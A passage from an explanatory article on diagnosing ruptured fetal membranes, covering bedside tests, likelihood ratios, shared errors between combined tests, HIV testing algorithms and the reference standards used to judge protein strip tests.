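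The stain works only once the fetus is mature enough. *Laboratory Investigations in the Rapid Diagnosis of Premature Rupture of Membranes* (Godhara and Pendse) reports that the fat does not appear in these cells before 34 weeks, so the test is useless until then. This is a serious drawback, since early ruptures are the most dangerous. *Comparative Evaluation of Evaporation Test and Various Other Tests for Detecting Rupture* (Brar, Bedi and colleagues, 1996) reports that even at 36 weeks, fewer than 10% of the cells contain fat, and that at term, fat from cells of the mother's vulva can cause false positives.

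Friedman and McElin's combination appears to have done better than its parts. Brar and colleagues quote an accuracy of 80.7% for Nile blue from the 1969 study. For nitrazine, *The accuracy of placental alpha-microglobuline-1 test* quotes 12.9% false negatives and 17.4% false positives, which works out at an accuracy of between 83% and 87%, depending on how many of the women had a rupture. (These are also the figures behind the nitrazine rates in the example above.)

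The 93% calls for caution. Accuracy is the share of all women whom the tests classify correctly, so it combines missed ruptures and false alarms, which do different kinds of harm. The researchers also seem to have picked the combination using the same 100 women on whom they measured it, which tends to make a result look better than it will in new patients. Finally, membranes often break during labour, so unless the researchers allowed for this, a negative result that was correct at the time of the test could have counted as an error.

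In a study published in 1981, Godhara and Pendse used nitrazine, the fern test and Nile blue on three groups of women at a hospital in Udaipur, India: 25 whose membranes had definitely ruptured, 100 who reported leaking before labour but whose diagnosis was in doubt, and 25 in early labour with intact membranes. The paper's total of 125 probably leaves out the last group. The table shows how often each test was right.

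| Test | Definite rupture | Doubtful cases | Intact membranes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrazine | 100% | 96% | 68% |
| Fern test | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| Nile blue | 88% | 90% | 100% |

Since no test was right every time, Godhara and Pendse argued that when tests are combined, "the error of one test can be corrected by others". Their figures make this plausible. Nitrazine rarely missed a rupture but was positive in 32% of the women with intact membranes, while the other two tests mostly erred by missing ruptures. A fern test could have identified many of nitrazine's false positives, and nitrazine could have detected some of the ruptures that the fern test missed. But Godhara and Pendse did not report how often the three tests together gave the right answer, so their study does not confirm the argument.

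Every error Godhara and Pendse list among the doubtful cases is a missed rupture, which implies that they counted all 100 women in that group as having one. Gupta and Gupta tested a similar group of 100 women and found that 20 had intact membranes. If some women in the Udaipur group did too, any positive results they had would have been counted as correct. Godhara and Pendse also wrote that they considered a rupture confirmed when all three tests were positive, so the tests may have helped set the standard used to judge them.

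Neither study shows how well a combination works for the women who most need it, those not in labour whose diagnosis is in doubt. Friedman and McElin tested only women in labour, in whom the fern test alone can be highly accurate. Godhara and Pendse included doubtful cases but gave no combined result and no count of false positives among them.

Gorodeski and colleagues combined pH paper, the fern test and Nile blue in patients who were not in active labour. They did each test on three samples from the same woman and gave a verdict if at least six of the nine results agreed. In women whose diagnosis was already known, this method produced no false positives and missed only 2% of ruptures in the first hour.

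In 26 women whose diagnosis was uncertain, the same procedure gave the right verdict in only 16. These were 5 of the 8 women whom the researchers later classified as having had intact membranes and 11 of the 18 with a rupture. In the other ten, it was wrong or undecided. The researchers concluded that in prolonged cases the three tests were no better than a clinical examination.

The group was small, and all 18 women with a rupture were tested at least five hours after it happened, when the tests miss more cases. Even so, the contrast with the clear cases is large. Nine results are also less evidence than they may seem. Taking three samples can make up for a badly prepared slide, but anything in a woman's vagina that causes a wrong fern test result is likely to be in all three.

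### Multiplying the likelihood ratios

Counting positives treats a blue strip and a fern pattern as equally good evidence, which they are not. With the rates used above, the likelihood ratios are:

- nitrazine positive: 0.87 ÷ 0.17 = 5.1
- nitrazine negative: 0.13 ÷ 0.83 = 0.16
- fern test positive: 0.90 ÷ 0.06 = 15
- fern test negative: 0.10 ÷ 0.94 = 0.11

If the two tests are conditionally independent, the ratio for any pair of results is the product of the separate ratios. For two positives, that is 5.1 × 15, or about 77.

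Suppose that before any tests, a woman has a 10% chance of having ruptured membranes, or odds of 0.10 ÷ 0.90 = 0.11. A blue strip raises the odds to 0.57, a probability of 36%. If her smear then shows ferns, the odds rise to about 8.5, a probability of 90%. A count of patients gives the same answer. Among 1,000 women like her, 100 have a rupture, and about 78 of them test positive on both tests. About 9 of the 900 women with intact membranes also test positive on both, so 78 of the 87 women with two positive tests, or 90%, have a rupture.

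The next table gives the probability of a rupture after each pair of results, for women who start at 10% and at 50%.

| Nitrazine | Fern test | Combined ratio | Starting at 10% | Starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 77 | 90% | 99% |
| Negative | Positive | 2.3 | 21% | 70% |
| Positive | Negative | 0.54 | 6% | 35% |
| Negative | Negative | 0.02 | 0.2% | 2% |

In the two middle rows the tests disagree, which would happen for about 209 of the 1,000 women in the 10% group. A rule that only counts positives treats both rows alike, since each has one positive. But ferns with a yellow strip make a rupture more likely than it was before the tests, while a blue strip without ferns makes it less likely. The fern test outweighs the strip in both cases because its rates are better in this example.

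What the clinician should do with a probability of 21% or 6% depends on the consequences. Böttcher and Felder use a standard formula for the lowest probability at which treatment is worthwhile:

treatment threshold = harm ÷ (harm + benefit)

Here, "harm" is the harm of treating someone without the condition, and "benefit" is the net benefit of treating someone with it. If the benefit of treating a rupture were nine times the harm of treating a woman without one, the threshold would be 1 ÷ 10, or 10%. Among women with a 10% chance of rupture before testing, the clinician would treat a woman with ferns and a yellow strip, but not one with a blue strip and no ferns.

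The threshold also determines whether a second test is worth doing. Newman and Kohn advise skipping it if neither result could change the decision. Suppose the clinician does the fern test first, again in a woman whose probability starts at 10%. If there are ferns, her probability rises to about 63%, and even a yellow strip would only bring it down to 21%, still above the threshold. If there are no ferns, it falls to about 1%, and a blue strip would only raise it to 6%, still below. The strip cannot change her treatment, so the clinician can leave it out.

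If the threshold were 5%, perhaps because a missed rupture would be especially dangerous, the strip would be worth doing after a negative smear, whereas at 30% it would be worth doing after a positive one.

This is an example of a more general result. Hershey, Cebul and Williams (1986), in *Clinical Guidelines for Using Two Dichotomous Tests*, compared ten strategies for a doctor with two yes-or-no tests. The strategies differed in which tests the doctor used, whether the doctor did them together or in sequence, and what the doctor did if the results disagreed. In a follow-up, *The Importance of Considering Single Testing When Two Tests Are Available* (1987), they showed that there is always some range of disease probabilities in which using one test is at least as good as using both.

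The figures in the worked example are probably too optimistic for doubtful cases. Among women who were not in labour, de Haan and colleagues found a likelihood ratio of only 1.7 for a positive fern test. The ratio for a blue nitrazine strip was 1.40 in the study of preterm patients behind England's advice against nitrazine. The product of these ratios is 2.4 instead of 77, so two positive results would raise a 10% chance of rupture to 21% rather than 90%. This is only a rough indication because the ratios come from different groups of women, but it suggests that a clinician can still have considerable doubt when two weak tests agree.

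Even these lower figures depend on conditional independence, which no one can check from each test's separate error rates. A ratio of 77 assumes that a woman with intact membranes is no more likely to have ferns if her strip is blue than if it isn't. Semen can cause both results, which is some reason to doubt this assumption, but testing it requires comparing the errors of both tests in the same women.

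## Choosing tests that do not share a source of error

Semen can make both the nitrazine test and the fern test falsely positive. McGregor and Johnson named it as a cause of wrongly diagnosed ruptures in a 1985 letter to a medical journal, *"Fig Leaf" Ferning and Positive Nitrazine Testing*. A clinician can therefore get two positive results from semen alone, without a rupture.

### How one contaminant changes the probability

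In the earlier example of 1,000 women, 100 of whom had a rupture, two positive results meant a 90% chance of a rupture. That figure assumed that the two tests' errors were unrelated, so both tests were wrong in only 0.17 × 0.06, or 1.0%, of the 900 women with intact membranes.

Now suppose that 3% of the women with intact membranes have semen in the vagina, and that it always makes both tests positive. The 3% is invented, and the overall error rates stay at 17% and 6%. The calculation then goes as follows:

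- Semen causes a double false positive in 27 of the 900 women.
- Among the other 873, nitrazine is wrongly positive in 126 and the fern test in 27.
- If those remaining errors are unrelated, they coincide in about 4 women (126 × 27 ÷ 873).

About 31 women with intact membranes therefore test positive on both, or 3.4% of them instead of 1.0%. Both tests are still positive for 78 of the women with ruptures, so the chance that a woman with two positives has a rupture is 78 ÷ 109, or about 72%. Each test is as accurate as before, so a clinician who knew only their separate error rates would still calculate 90%.

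Statisticians describe the difference with a *covariance*, which measures how much more often two results occur together than they would by chance. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* uses one covariance for people with the condition and another for people without it. In terms of positive results, the formulas are:

both positive, membranes intact = FP₁ × FP₂ + c₀

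both positive, membranes ruptured = Se₁ × Se₂ + c₁

FP is a test's false-positive rate and Se is its sensitivity. Conditional independence means c₀ and c₁ are both zero. In the semen example, c₀ is 3.4% − 1.0%, or 2.4 percentage points. *Asymptotic confidence intervals for the difference and the ratio* (2024) traces this model to a 1985 paper by Vacek and calls conditional independence an unrealistic assumption in practice.

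The value of c₀ is limited because two tests cannot both be wrong more often than the better one is wrong. In this example, the joint false-positive rate cannot exceed 6%. At that limit, every woman with a false-positive fern result also has a blue strip. If the tests are still independent among women with a rupture, the chance of rupture after two positives is 59%, lower than the 63% after a positive fern test alone. The second positive lowers the probability because a blue strip accompanies every false-positive fern result but only 87% of the true positives.

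The two covariances affect different decisions. In *Conditional Dependence Between Tests Affects the Diagnosis and Surveillance of Animal Diseases*, Stryhn, Lind and colleagues (2000) point out that when tests tend to give false positives in the same cases, requiring all of them to be positive eliminates fewer false alarms than expected. When they tend to miss the same cases, accepting any single positive catches fewer cases than expected. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that these shared misses make the second test less sensitive among people who tested negative on the first, who are the people for whom the clinician wanted a second opinion.

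*A joint meta-analysis framework for the accuracy of two diagnostic tests* (2026) presents a method for pooling studies of paired tests that estimates the two covariances separately, because they can differ. The method uses the number of people with each combination of results, which many studies do not publish.

Choosing tests that work in different ways is common advice, but such tests can still share a source of error. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* argues that conditional independence is reasonable to assume only if the tests rely on different biology, such as inspecting tissue by eye and detecting a microbe's DNA. Yet semen can cause false positives on both the nitrazine test, which responds to acidity, and the fern test, which responds to salt and protein.

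### Ruptures that several tests miss together

The study by Ng and colleagues gives some evidence that tests can also miss the same ruptures. Of the 187 women with a rupture, pooling identified 162, nitrazine 145 and the fern test 117. The two-of-three rule identified 146, but would have identified about 160 if the tests had missed ruptures independently.

If the weaker tests instead caught only ruptures that the stronger ones also caught, every woman with ferns would have a blue nitrazine strip, and every woman with a blue strip would have a pool. At least two tests would then be positive exactly when nitrazine was, in 145 women (77.5%). The actual result differs by one woman. Ng and colleagues published the totals behind this comparison but did not make it themselves.

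The match does not prove that the misses overlapped in this way, because other patterns fit the same totals. For example, nitrazine and the fern test may have failed mostly in the same women, while pooling failed in different ones. All the totals would be the same if 41 women had a pool but no other positive result, and all 25 women without a pool were positive on both other tests.

A clinician who diagnosed a rupture from any single positive result would have missed 25 women in the first pattern and none in the second. Only a count of the women with each combination of results could show which pattern is closer to the truth. But the totals rule out complete independence as a good description of these women, because at least 91 of them must have been positive on all three tests, and independence would give about 79.

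A lack of fluid is still the most likely cause of these misses, because Ng and colleagues took the samples for nitrazine and the fern test from the pool if there was one, and otherwise from the posterior fornix. Half of the women had been leaking for 90 minutes or less, so small leaks or poor sampling probably caused most of the misses, rather than fluid draining away over a day.

Even a chemically unrelated test may not help when the membranes ruptured long ago. *Diagnosis of preterm rupture of membranes*, the 1990 comparison of nitrazine and ferning in preterm patients, also tested for alpha-fetoprotein, which is normally present in amniotic fluid and absent from vaginal secretions. Like the other two tests, it became less accurate when the membranes had been ruptured for more than 24 hours. The drop in accuracy presumably reflects more missed ruptures, since women with intact membranes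 have no time of rupture.

Blood in the fluid also interfered with both nitrazine and the alpha-fetoprotein test. The fern test tolerates a small amount of blood, so when the sample is slightly pink, it would be better to pair either test with the fern test than with the other. The researchers concluded that alpha-fetoprotein offered no significant advantage over the two older tests.

Ng and colleagues had more success with a strip for another protein, PAMG-1. The strip missed eight ruptures, and the rule requiring at least two of three positive bedside tests missed 41, but they missed none of the same ones. Unrelated errors would have led to about two shared misses, so finding none is compatible with independence, but it is very different from the result for the bedside tests.

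The amount of fluid each test needs probably explains this. The strip turns positive at 5 nanograms of PAMG-1 per millilitre, and amniotic fluid contains 2,000 to 25,000, so the strip should detect even fluid diluted several hundred times. Ng and colleagues suspect that their eight misses came from faulty sampling, since seven of the women had a visible pool. The study could still have missed a leak too small for any of the tests to detect, because the researchers confirmed ruptures after admission by an examination that found no membranes or by a wet pad.

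*The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) describes both positive and negative dependence between tests. Tests tend to miss the same patients if they share a biological basis or if they all detect severe cases more easily than mild ones. They can also miss different patients if each identifies a different subgroup of people with the condition. The covariance is then negative, and using both tests catches more cases than the independence formula predicts.

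### Choosing a third test by what it can rule out

After a blue strip and ferning, the clinician may want a third test before deciding on treatment. That test's published accuracy is a poor guide to how useful it will be. The table continues the semen example with three possible tests, which all have a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10% and differ only in how they respond to semen. The calculation assumes that the tests are otherwise independent.

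| Third test's response to semen | Women with intact membranes and three positives (of 900) | Chance of rupture after three positives |
|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 27 | 70% |
| Positive as often as in other women | 3 | 95% |
| Never positive | Fewer than 1 | 99% |

Before the third test, the chance of a rupture was 72%. A positive result on a test that semen always triggers barely changes that, leaving it at about 70%. A positive result on a test that semen never triggers makes a rupture nearly certain, because semen caused most of the cases in which the first two tests were both falsely positive.

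In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018), the philosopher Jonah Schupbach turns this idea into a general rule. He argues that several ways of detecting the same thing are usefully diverse when each new detection can rule out a rival explanation that the earlier ones had not ruled out. The hypothesis being tested should explain well why the new method gives a positive result, while the rival should lead us to expect a negative one.

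His main example is the jittery movement of tiny particles in water. The botanist Robert Brown saw it in 1827 in the pollen of one plant and suspected that the grains' unusual size and shape caused it. He then saw the same movement in pollen from other plants, which ruled that out. The pollen might still have been moving because it was alive, so he tried powdered minerals, and they moved too. Physicists later explained the movement by the motion of the liquid's molecules.

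These experiments were far from independent, because they used similar equipment and the same liquid. A fault in one would have been a reason to doubt the others. Schupbach argues that they were still diverse enough, because each one changed the feature that a particular rival explanation depended on. He concludes that independence is the wrong way to define this kind of diversity.

His argument convincingly explains how scientists choose their next experiment. But the covariance still matters to a clinician, who needs a probability at the end. In the semen example, the two approaches agree because the whole covariance comes from one rival explanation and disappears once a test has ruled that explanation out. In practice, a clinician can think of rival explanations at the bedside, while estimating a covariance requires data from many women.

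Changing the method can also expose a shared error. Schupbach mentions the mesosome, a bag-shaped structure that biologists saw in early electron microscope images of bacteria. More images made the same way would have kept showing it. But the structure appeared only when samples were prepared in certain ways, which showed that the preparation had created it.

If a woman's strip turns blue and her fluid shows ferning, repeating the strip on the same fluid cannot rule out semen. Asking whether she has recently had sex is more useful, although a yes doesn't exclude a rupture. Seeing fluid pass out of the cervix is better still, because neither semen nor urine would explain it. If all her tests are negative, her membranes may be intact or the leak may be too small to detect, and the useful next step is one that needs less fluid or gives it time to collect.

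### When varied evidence confirms less

Philosophers use the term *variety-of-evidence thesis* for the idea that, other things being equal, more varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly. Most people would expect this to hold for tests, with two different tests providing stronger evidence than the same test done twice. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments*, Hartmann and Bovens (2001) examined the thesis with a mathematical model and found an exception.

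In the model, an instrument is either perfectly reliable or completely uninformative, and nobody knows in advance which. An uninformative instrument gives a positive result at random with some fixed probability, whatever the truth. Two positives in a row from the same instrument support the hypothesis partly because they make it more likely that the instrument works, since a random one would often have given a positive and a negative. Two positives from separate instruments are weaker evidence that either instrument works, because one may be reliable and the other not.

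Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, gives the condition under which two positive results from one instrument are stronger evidence than one from each of two instruments. The condition is (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) > 0.5, where *r* is the probability that an instrument is reliable and *a* is the probability that an unreliable one gives a positive. It holds only if the instrument is probably unreliable and an unreliable instrument usually gives a negative.

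Claveau objects that real errors are rarely random in this way. If an economist computes a misleading correlation from a dataset, running the same command again will give the same number. He therefore changes the model so that an unreliable source has a fixed bias and always gives the same answer, which means a second result from that source adds no information.

The next table applies both versions to a hypothesis that starts at 50%, with *r* at 10% and *a* at 20%.

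| Source of the two positive results | After the first | After the second |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent instruments | 61% | 71% |
| Same instrument, random errors | 61% | 79% |
| Same instrument, fixed bias | 61% | 61% |

In the bedside tests, a badly prepared slide can cause something close to a random error, while semen can cause a fixed bias. Because of that bias, the nine results that Gorodeski and colleagues collected from each woman provided less evidence than nine independent results would have.

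Even with fixed bias, the thesis can fail when sources share some reasons for error but not others, as they often do. In 2011, the OPERA experiment measured subatomic particles called neutrinos apparently travelling faster than light. A second experiment, ICARUS, used the same neutrino beam but a different detector, so it could reveal a fault in OPERA's detector but not one in the beam. When Claveau allowed for such partial independence, he found that more independence could sometimes weaken the evidence, but only if each source had less than an 18% chance of being reliable.

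Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, later found exceptions even with sources that are probably reliable, when the results concern different signs of the same hypothesis. Suppose one examiner looks for two signs of a condition. Each sign appears in 20% of people with the condition and 2% of people without it, independently of the other. There is a 90% chance that the examiner is reliable, a 5% chance that they always report a sign, and a 5% chance that they never do.

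If the probability of the condition starts at 50%, a report of the first sign raises it to 77%. A report of the second sign then lowers it to 63%, by Claveau and Grenier's formulas. Only 4% of people with the condition have both signs, so an examiner who reports both is quite likely to be one who reports signs whether or not they are present. A second report of the first sign would have left the probability at 77%.

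Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best a rule of thumb with exceptions. This exception matters less for the bedside tests, because each usually detects a large share of ruptures, so several true positives in the same woman are unsurprising. It would matter more for rare signs that all depend on one person's judgement.

All these models also simplify unreliability. Osimani and Landes (2021) point out in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* that both the random and the fixed-bias versions treat an unreliable instrument as giving no information. Most medical tests make errors but are still right more often than chance, so the models are more useful for showing that exceptions are possible than for estimating how often they occur.

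### How HIV programmes screen for shared errors

HIV testing has a formal version of the rule. Rapid HIV tests contain proteins from the virus, or copies of them, and react when antibodies in a person's blood bind to these proteins. Occasionally an antibody unrelated to HIV also binds. If two brands use the same viral protein, that antibody can make both tests falsely positive.

*The Evaluation of a Rapid In Situ HIV Confirmation Test* (Klarkowski, Wazome and colleagues, 2009) reports what looks like this problem in Bukavu, Democratic Republic of Congo. A programme there diagnosed HIV when two different rapid tests were positive. The researchers checked 229 such samples with a western blot, a laboratory test that shows which viral proteins the antibodies bind to. The blot did not confirm HIV in 24 of them (10.5%).

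In 12 of those 24 samples, the western blot showed a reaction only to gp41, a protein that several rapid tests use as a target. The researchers considered misdirected antibodies the main cause, but they could not follow up the 24 people, some of whom may have been in the early stages of a real infection. The strength of the reactions was also informative, as the western blot confirmed none of the 17 samples in which at least one rapid test had shown only a faint line.

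Since 2019, the World Health Organization (WHO) has recommended that every country require three consecutive positive tests for an HIV diagnosis. WHO's *Preventing HIV misdiagnosis* (2023) cites a model in which 1% of the people tested have HIV. Requiring three positives instead of two reduces false diagnoses from about 47 to about 1 per 100,000 people. However, *Designing HIV Testing Algorithms Based on 2015 WHO Guidelines* (Kosack, Shanks and colleagues, 2017) points out that the models behind WHO's strategies assumed that the tests shared no false reactions.

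Kosack and colleagues measured how far real tests depart from that assumption by running eight rapid tests on 1,474 HIV-negative samples from six African sites. One of the tests, Determine, is a common first choice because it is cheap and very sensitive, but it gave 124 false positives. The table compares four tests that could be paired with it. The last column, calculated from their counts, shows how many errors would have coincided by chance.

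| Second test | False positives | Shared with Determine | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vikia | 61 | 46 | 5 |
| First Response | 142 | 23 | 12 |
| SD Bioline | 43 | 9 | 4 |
| Stat-Pak | 10 | 6 | 1 |

First Response gave more than twice as many false positives as Vikia but shared only half as many with Determine. First Response would therefore have been better than Vikia for confirming a positive result from Determine, despite its lower specificity. SD Bioline and Stat-Pak were better than either.

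These counts overstate how often errors occur and coincide in ordinary practice, because the researchers deliberately included every sample that had given an inconclusive result at its original site. The comparison between tests is fairer because all of them were run on the same samples.

*Quality HIV Testing* (Msimanga, 2023) advises against using two products from the same manufacturer. Companies also sell each other's products under new names, so different brands may contain the same viral proteins. This simple precaution is not sufficient, though, because three-quarters of Vikia's false positives were also false positives on Determine, which came from a different manufacturer.

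WHO therefore recommends that countries check combinations of tests before adopting them. *Heterogeneity of false reactivity profiles of HIV assays* (Accrombessi, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works. A country collects about 100–230 blood samples from people without HIV and runs every candidate test on all of them, using two production batches of each test. Any positive is an error, so the laboratory can see which tests are wrong on the same sample. The country then chooses three tests that make few errors and share few or none. The tests used to establish that the samples were negative cannot be candidates, because any sample on which they gave a false positive would already have been excluded.

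In nine of the 14 countries in the analysis, at least one pair of tests shared a false reaction. The pairs differed between countries, so a combination that is safe in one may not be safe in another. For example, three pairs that shared errors in Mali shared none in Zambia. Small sample sizes probably account for some of this variation. If two tests are never wrong together on 200 samples, their true rate of shared error could still be as high as about 1.5%.

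WHO also advises against using a third test as a tiebreaker when the first two disagree. A tiebreaker gives the same result as the two-of-three rule for the bedside tests, since two positives are enough. In one study that WHO cites, 123 of 129 false HIV diagnoses came from tiebreakers. Most people who take an HIV test don't have the virus, so when the first test is positive and the second negative, the first is usually wrong, and a third test that shares its error will confirm the mistake. The two-of-three rule is easier to defend for women who report leaking fluid, because rupture is much more common among them than HIV is among people tested for it, and a missed rupture can be dangerous within days.

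Obstetricians could screen the bedside tests in a similar way. They would take swabs from women whose membranes are known to be intact, including some who have recently had sex or have an infection, and count how often nitrazine and the fern test are both positive on the same swab.

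## Settling doubtful cases and measuring accuracy without a visible truth

To check whether tests share errors, obstetricians need to try them on women whose membranes they know to be intact. In a doubtful case, nobody knows whether the membranes are intact, because the usual tests give conflicting results. The clinician can still collect other evidence and, as a last resort, inject dye into the amniotic sac to see whether it leaks out. Researchers have a harder problem, because they want to measure a test's accuracy in the women whose true state is hardest to establish.

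### When the bedside tests conflict

The simplest step is to wait and take a fresh sample. Some leaks stop and start, so a woman with no visible fluid in the morning may have a pool by the evening. For this reason, *The accuracy of placental alpha-microglobuline-1 test*, a 2015 study from Tehran, repeated the bedside tests in some women one to three days after admission. It describes 20 women with a rupture who at first had a positive protein test but at least one negative bedside test. Obvious signs of rupture appeared within a day in 16 of them, within two days in three, and within a week in the last. However, signs that appear later don't prove that the membranes had already ruptured at the first test, because they could have broken in between.

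The clinician can also use ultrasound to estimate the fluid left around the fetus. A low volume makes a rupture more likely, but ACOG considers the scan a useful addition rather than a diagnosis, and Nwankwo and colleagues advise against relying on it alone. Fluid can be low because the fetus is producing little urine, and a small leak may leave the volume normal. Semen or a vaginal infection cannot affect the scan, so it does not share the main causes of false positives on the nitrazine and fern tests.

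If the diagnosis is still unclear, the next step is usually a protein test. *Laboratory Tests for the Diagnosis of Rupture of Membranes*, a review published in January 2026, recommends using one only when the physical examination, nitrazine and the fern test leave the diagnosis in doubt. The protein test's accuracy in these difficult cases therefore matters much more than its accuracy in straightforward ones.

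### How a protein strip works

The best-known strip, AmniSure, detects PAMG-1 (placental alpha microglobulin-1), a protein from the lining of the pregnant uterus. The Tehran study reports that its concentration in amniotic fluid is roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times that in cervical secretions. The strip's low cut-off of 5 nanograms per millilitre lets it detect very dilute fluid but leaves a smaller margin against contamination. Blood or bacterial vaginosis can raise the level in the vagina to about 3 nanograms per millilitre.

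The clinician holds a swab in the vagina for a minute, with no need for a speculum, then rinses it in a vial of solvent for another minute and dips the test strip into the liquid. As the liquid moves up the strip, antibodies with a coloured label attach to any PAMG-1. A band of fixed antibodies further along traps the labelled protein and forms a visible line. A control line should appear in every test to show that the strip has worked. After five to ten minutes, two lines mean a positive result, and the control line alone means a negative one. If no line appears, the clinician repeats the test.

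The strips themselves can also fail. In 2018, the FDA announced a recall of about 40,500 AmniSure strips that did not show a control line. A 2007 FDA record describes weak or false-negative results caused by a "hook effect", which occurs when a sample contains too much of the protein. The labelled antibodies and the fixed ones then bind to separate protein molecules, so few labelled antibodies stick to the band and the line is faint or missing. The bedside tests tend to miss ruptures when there is too little fluid, but the hook effect is most likely when there is plenty, so a clinician who looks for a pool of fluid would probably catch the error.

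Other brands detect different proteins. ROM Plus detects IGFBP-1 and alpha-fetoprotein, while Actim PROM detects only IGFBP-1. Nwankwo and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of earlier studies, in which AmniSure had a sensitivity of 96.7% and a specificity of 98.3%, compared with 95.4% and 92.9% for Actim PROM. These figures give likelihood ratios for a positive result of about 57 for AmniSure and 13 for Actim PROM, far higher than the 1.4 for nitrazine and 1.7 for the fern test in difficult cases. Any errors in the reference standard used to judge the tests would make these ratios less reliable.

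### Injecting dye into the amniotic sac

The most direct test is to colour the amniotic fluid and see whether it leaks out. Guided by ultrasound, a doctor passes a needle through the woman's abdomen into the amniotic sac and injects a blue dye, indigo carmine. The woman wears a tampon or pad, which staff remove and inspect 20–30 minutes later. Blue fluid in the vagina means the membranes have broken.

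Even this test can give a false positive. ACOG warns that the mother's urine also turns blue or blue-green, because her body absorbs some of the dye and her kidneys remove it. A woman with intact membranes who leaks urine could therefore stain a pad. Seeing blue fluid come through the cervix would confirm that the membranes have ruptured. The test could also miss a leak that stops while the tampon is in place.

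The greater drawback is that the needle can itself rupture the membranes or cause infection, placental abruption or miscarriage. Igbinosa, Moore and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of rapid immunoassays for rupture of fetal membranes*, put the risk of miscarriage from such a procedure at 0.1–2%. Nwankwo and colleagues warn against using methylene blue as the dye, because it can destroy the fetus's red blood cells and reduce the blood's ability to carry oxygen. Indigo carmine has been in short supply, and ACOG mentions fluorescein as a possible substitute.

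ACOG therefore reserves the dye test for cases that remain unclear after a full evaluation and in which the expected benefit outweighs the risk. Few researchers use it as a reference standard because they would have to put a needle into the uterus of every woman in the study, including those who clearly do not need the test.

### What the accuracy studies measured

Most researchers have used a less invasive standard instead. The table shows how researchers in three studies of protein strips decided which women had a rupture. The first study is Cousins, Smok and colleagues (2005), *AmniSure Placental Alpha Microglobulin-1 Rapid Immunoassay versus Standard Diagnostic Methods for Detection*, and the last is Rogers, Scott and Block (2016), *Accurate Point-of-Care Detection of Ruptured Fetal Membranes*.

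| Study | Strip | Women | Reference standard | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cousins and colleagues | AmniSure | 203 | Bedside tests, with seven disagreements retested | 98.9% | 100% |
| Tehran study | AmniSure | 100 | Several days' observation, ultrasound or progress to delivery | 98.9% | 92.8% |
| Rogers and colleagues | ROM Plus | 75, of whom 67 had a confirmed diagnosis | Three further protein tests | 100% | 94.8% |

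Some of these percentages come from very few women. Only 14 of the women in Tehran had intact membranes, so the specificity of 92.8% reflects a single error. By the usual statistical methods, the true figure could be anywhere from about 66% to almost 100%. ROM Plus's sensitivity of 100% comes from nine ruptures and has a similar range.

The one false positive in the Tehran study is open to question. The woman was 18 weeks pregnant and had noticed a leak after doctors put a stitch in her cervix. Her strip was positive but her bedside tests were negative, and a week later all her tests were negative. The researchers counted the strip as wrong, but ACOG notes that membranes occasionally stop leaking and the fluid returns to normal, so the strip may have detected a real leak that later stopped.

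The mix of patients also limits these results. In Tehran, 86% of the women had a rupture, as did 89% of those studied by Ng and colleagues, who took the final diagnosis from case notes. Such groups probably include many women with an obvious leak, in whom almost any test does well. The Tehran researchers also excluded women with vaginal bleeding, although bleeding makes diagnosis harder.

The manufacturer of ROM Plus funded the study by Rogers and colleagues and paid consulting fees to one of its three authors, which is another reason for caution. According to the paper, the company had no influence on the study's design or content. The funding makes the choice of reference standard more important, though it does not show that the results are wrong.

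### Using the bedside tests as the truth

ACOG objects to the research on protein tests mainly because most of the studies, including Cousins and colleagues, used pooling, nitrazine and ferning as the reference standard. Such a study can show that a strip agrees with the bedside tests when their results are clear. It provides little evidence of the strip's accuracy in women whose bedside results are equivocal, who are the only ones who need it.

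The choice of standard also decides which test gets the blame for a disagreement. Vafaei, Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Trimester-Specific Diagnostic Accuracy of Amniotic Fluid α-Fetoprotein for Detecting Preterm Premature Rupture*, gave both AmniSure and the fern test to 177 women with a suspected preterm rupture. They published the number of women with each pair of results:

| | Fern test positive | Fern test negative |
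|---|---|---|
| AmniSure positive | 111 | 11 |
| AmniSure negative | 1 | 54 |

If we take AmniSure's results as the truth, the fern test missed 11 of 122 ruptures, so its sensitivity was 91%, and its specificity was 98%. If we take the fern test's results as the truth, AmniSure gave those 11 women false alarms, and its sensitivity was 99% but its specificity only 83%. The table doesn't show which assumption is correct.

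Vafaei and colleagues used AmniSure as the standard for scoring a laboratory measurement of alpha-fetoprotein. The measurement had an AUROC of 0.925, but they acknowledge that the choice of standard may have biased this result. Errors in the bedside tests could also have passed into it, because earlier researchers had established AmniSure's accuracy partly by comparing it with those tests. Errors can spread in a similar way when AI researchers use one model's judgements as labels for training or scoring a probe.

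Circularity can also make a strip look worse than it is. ACOG cites false-positive rates of 19–30% for protein tests in women who had symptoms of labour and apparently intact membranes. The lower figure comes from 90 women in preterm labour, 17 of whom had a positive AmniSure result. The higher comes from women in labour at term, where 25 of 81 tested positive, compared with 6 of 125 who were not in labour. In both groups, doctors had judged the membranes intact from the examination and bedside tests, so some of the "false" positives may have been small leaks that only the strip detected.

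Four of the 17 women in preterm labour with a positive strip also had the dye test, and none of the four had leaked dye six hours later, so an undetected rupture is unlikely in them. Their strips may have been positive because contractions squeezed a little fluid through natural pores in the membranes, or because inflammation left microscopic holes. In either case the strip would have correctly detected amniotic fluid in the vagina, but a clinician who inferred a rupture from it would be wrong.

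The difference is large enough to change a diagnosis. If a woman with a 20% chance of a rupture has a positive strip test, her chance rises to 93% at the pooled specificity of 98.3%. If the false-positive rate is really 19–30%, as it may be in labour, her chance rises only to between 45% and 56%.

### Retesting only the disagreements

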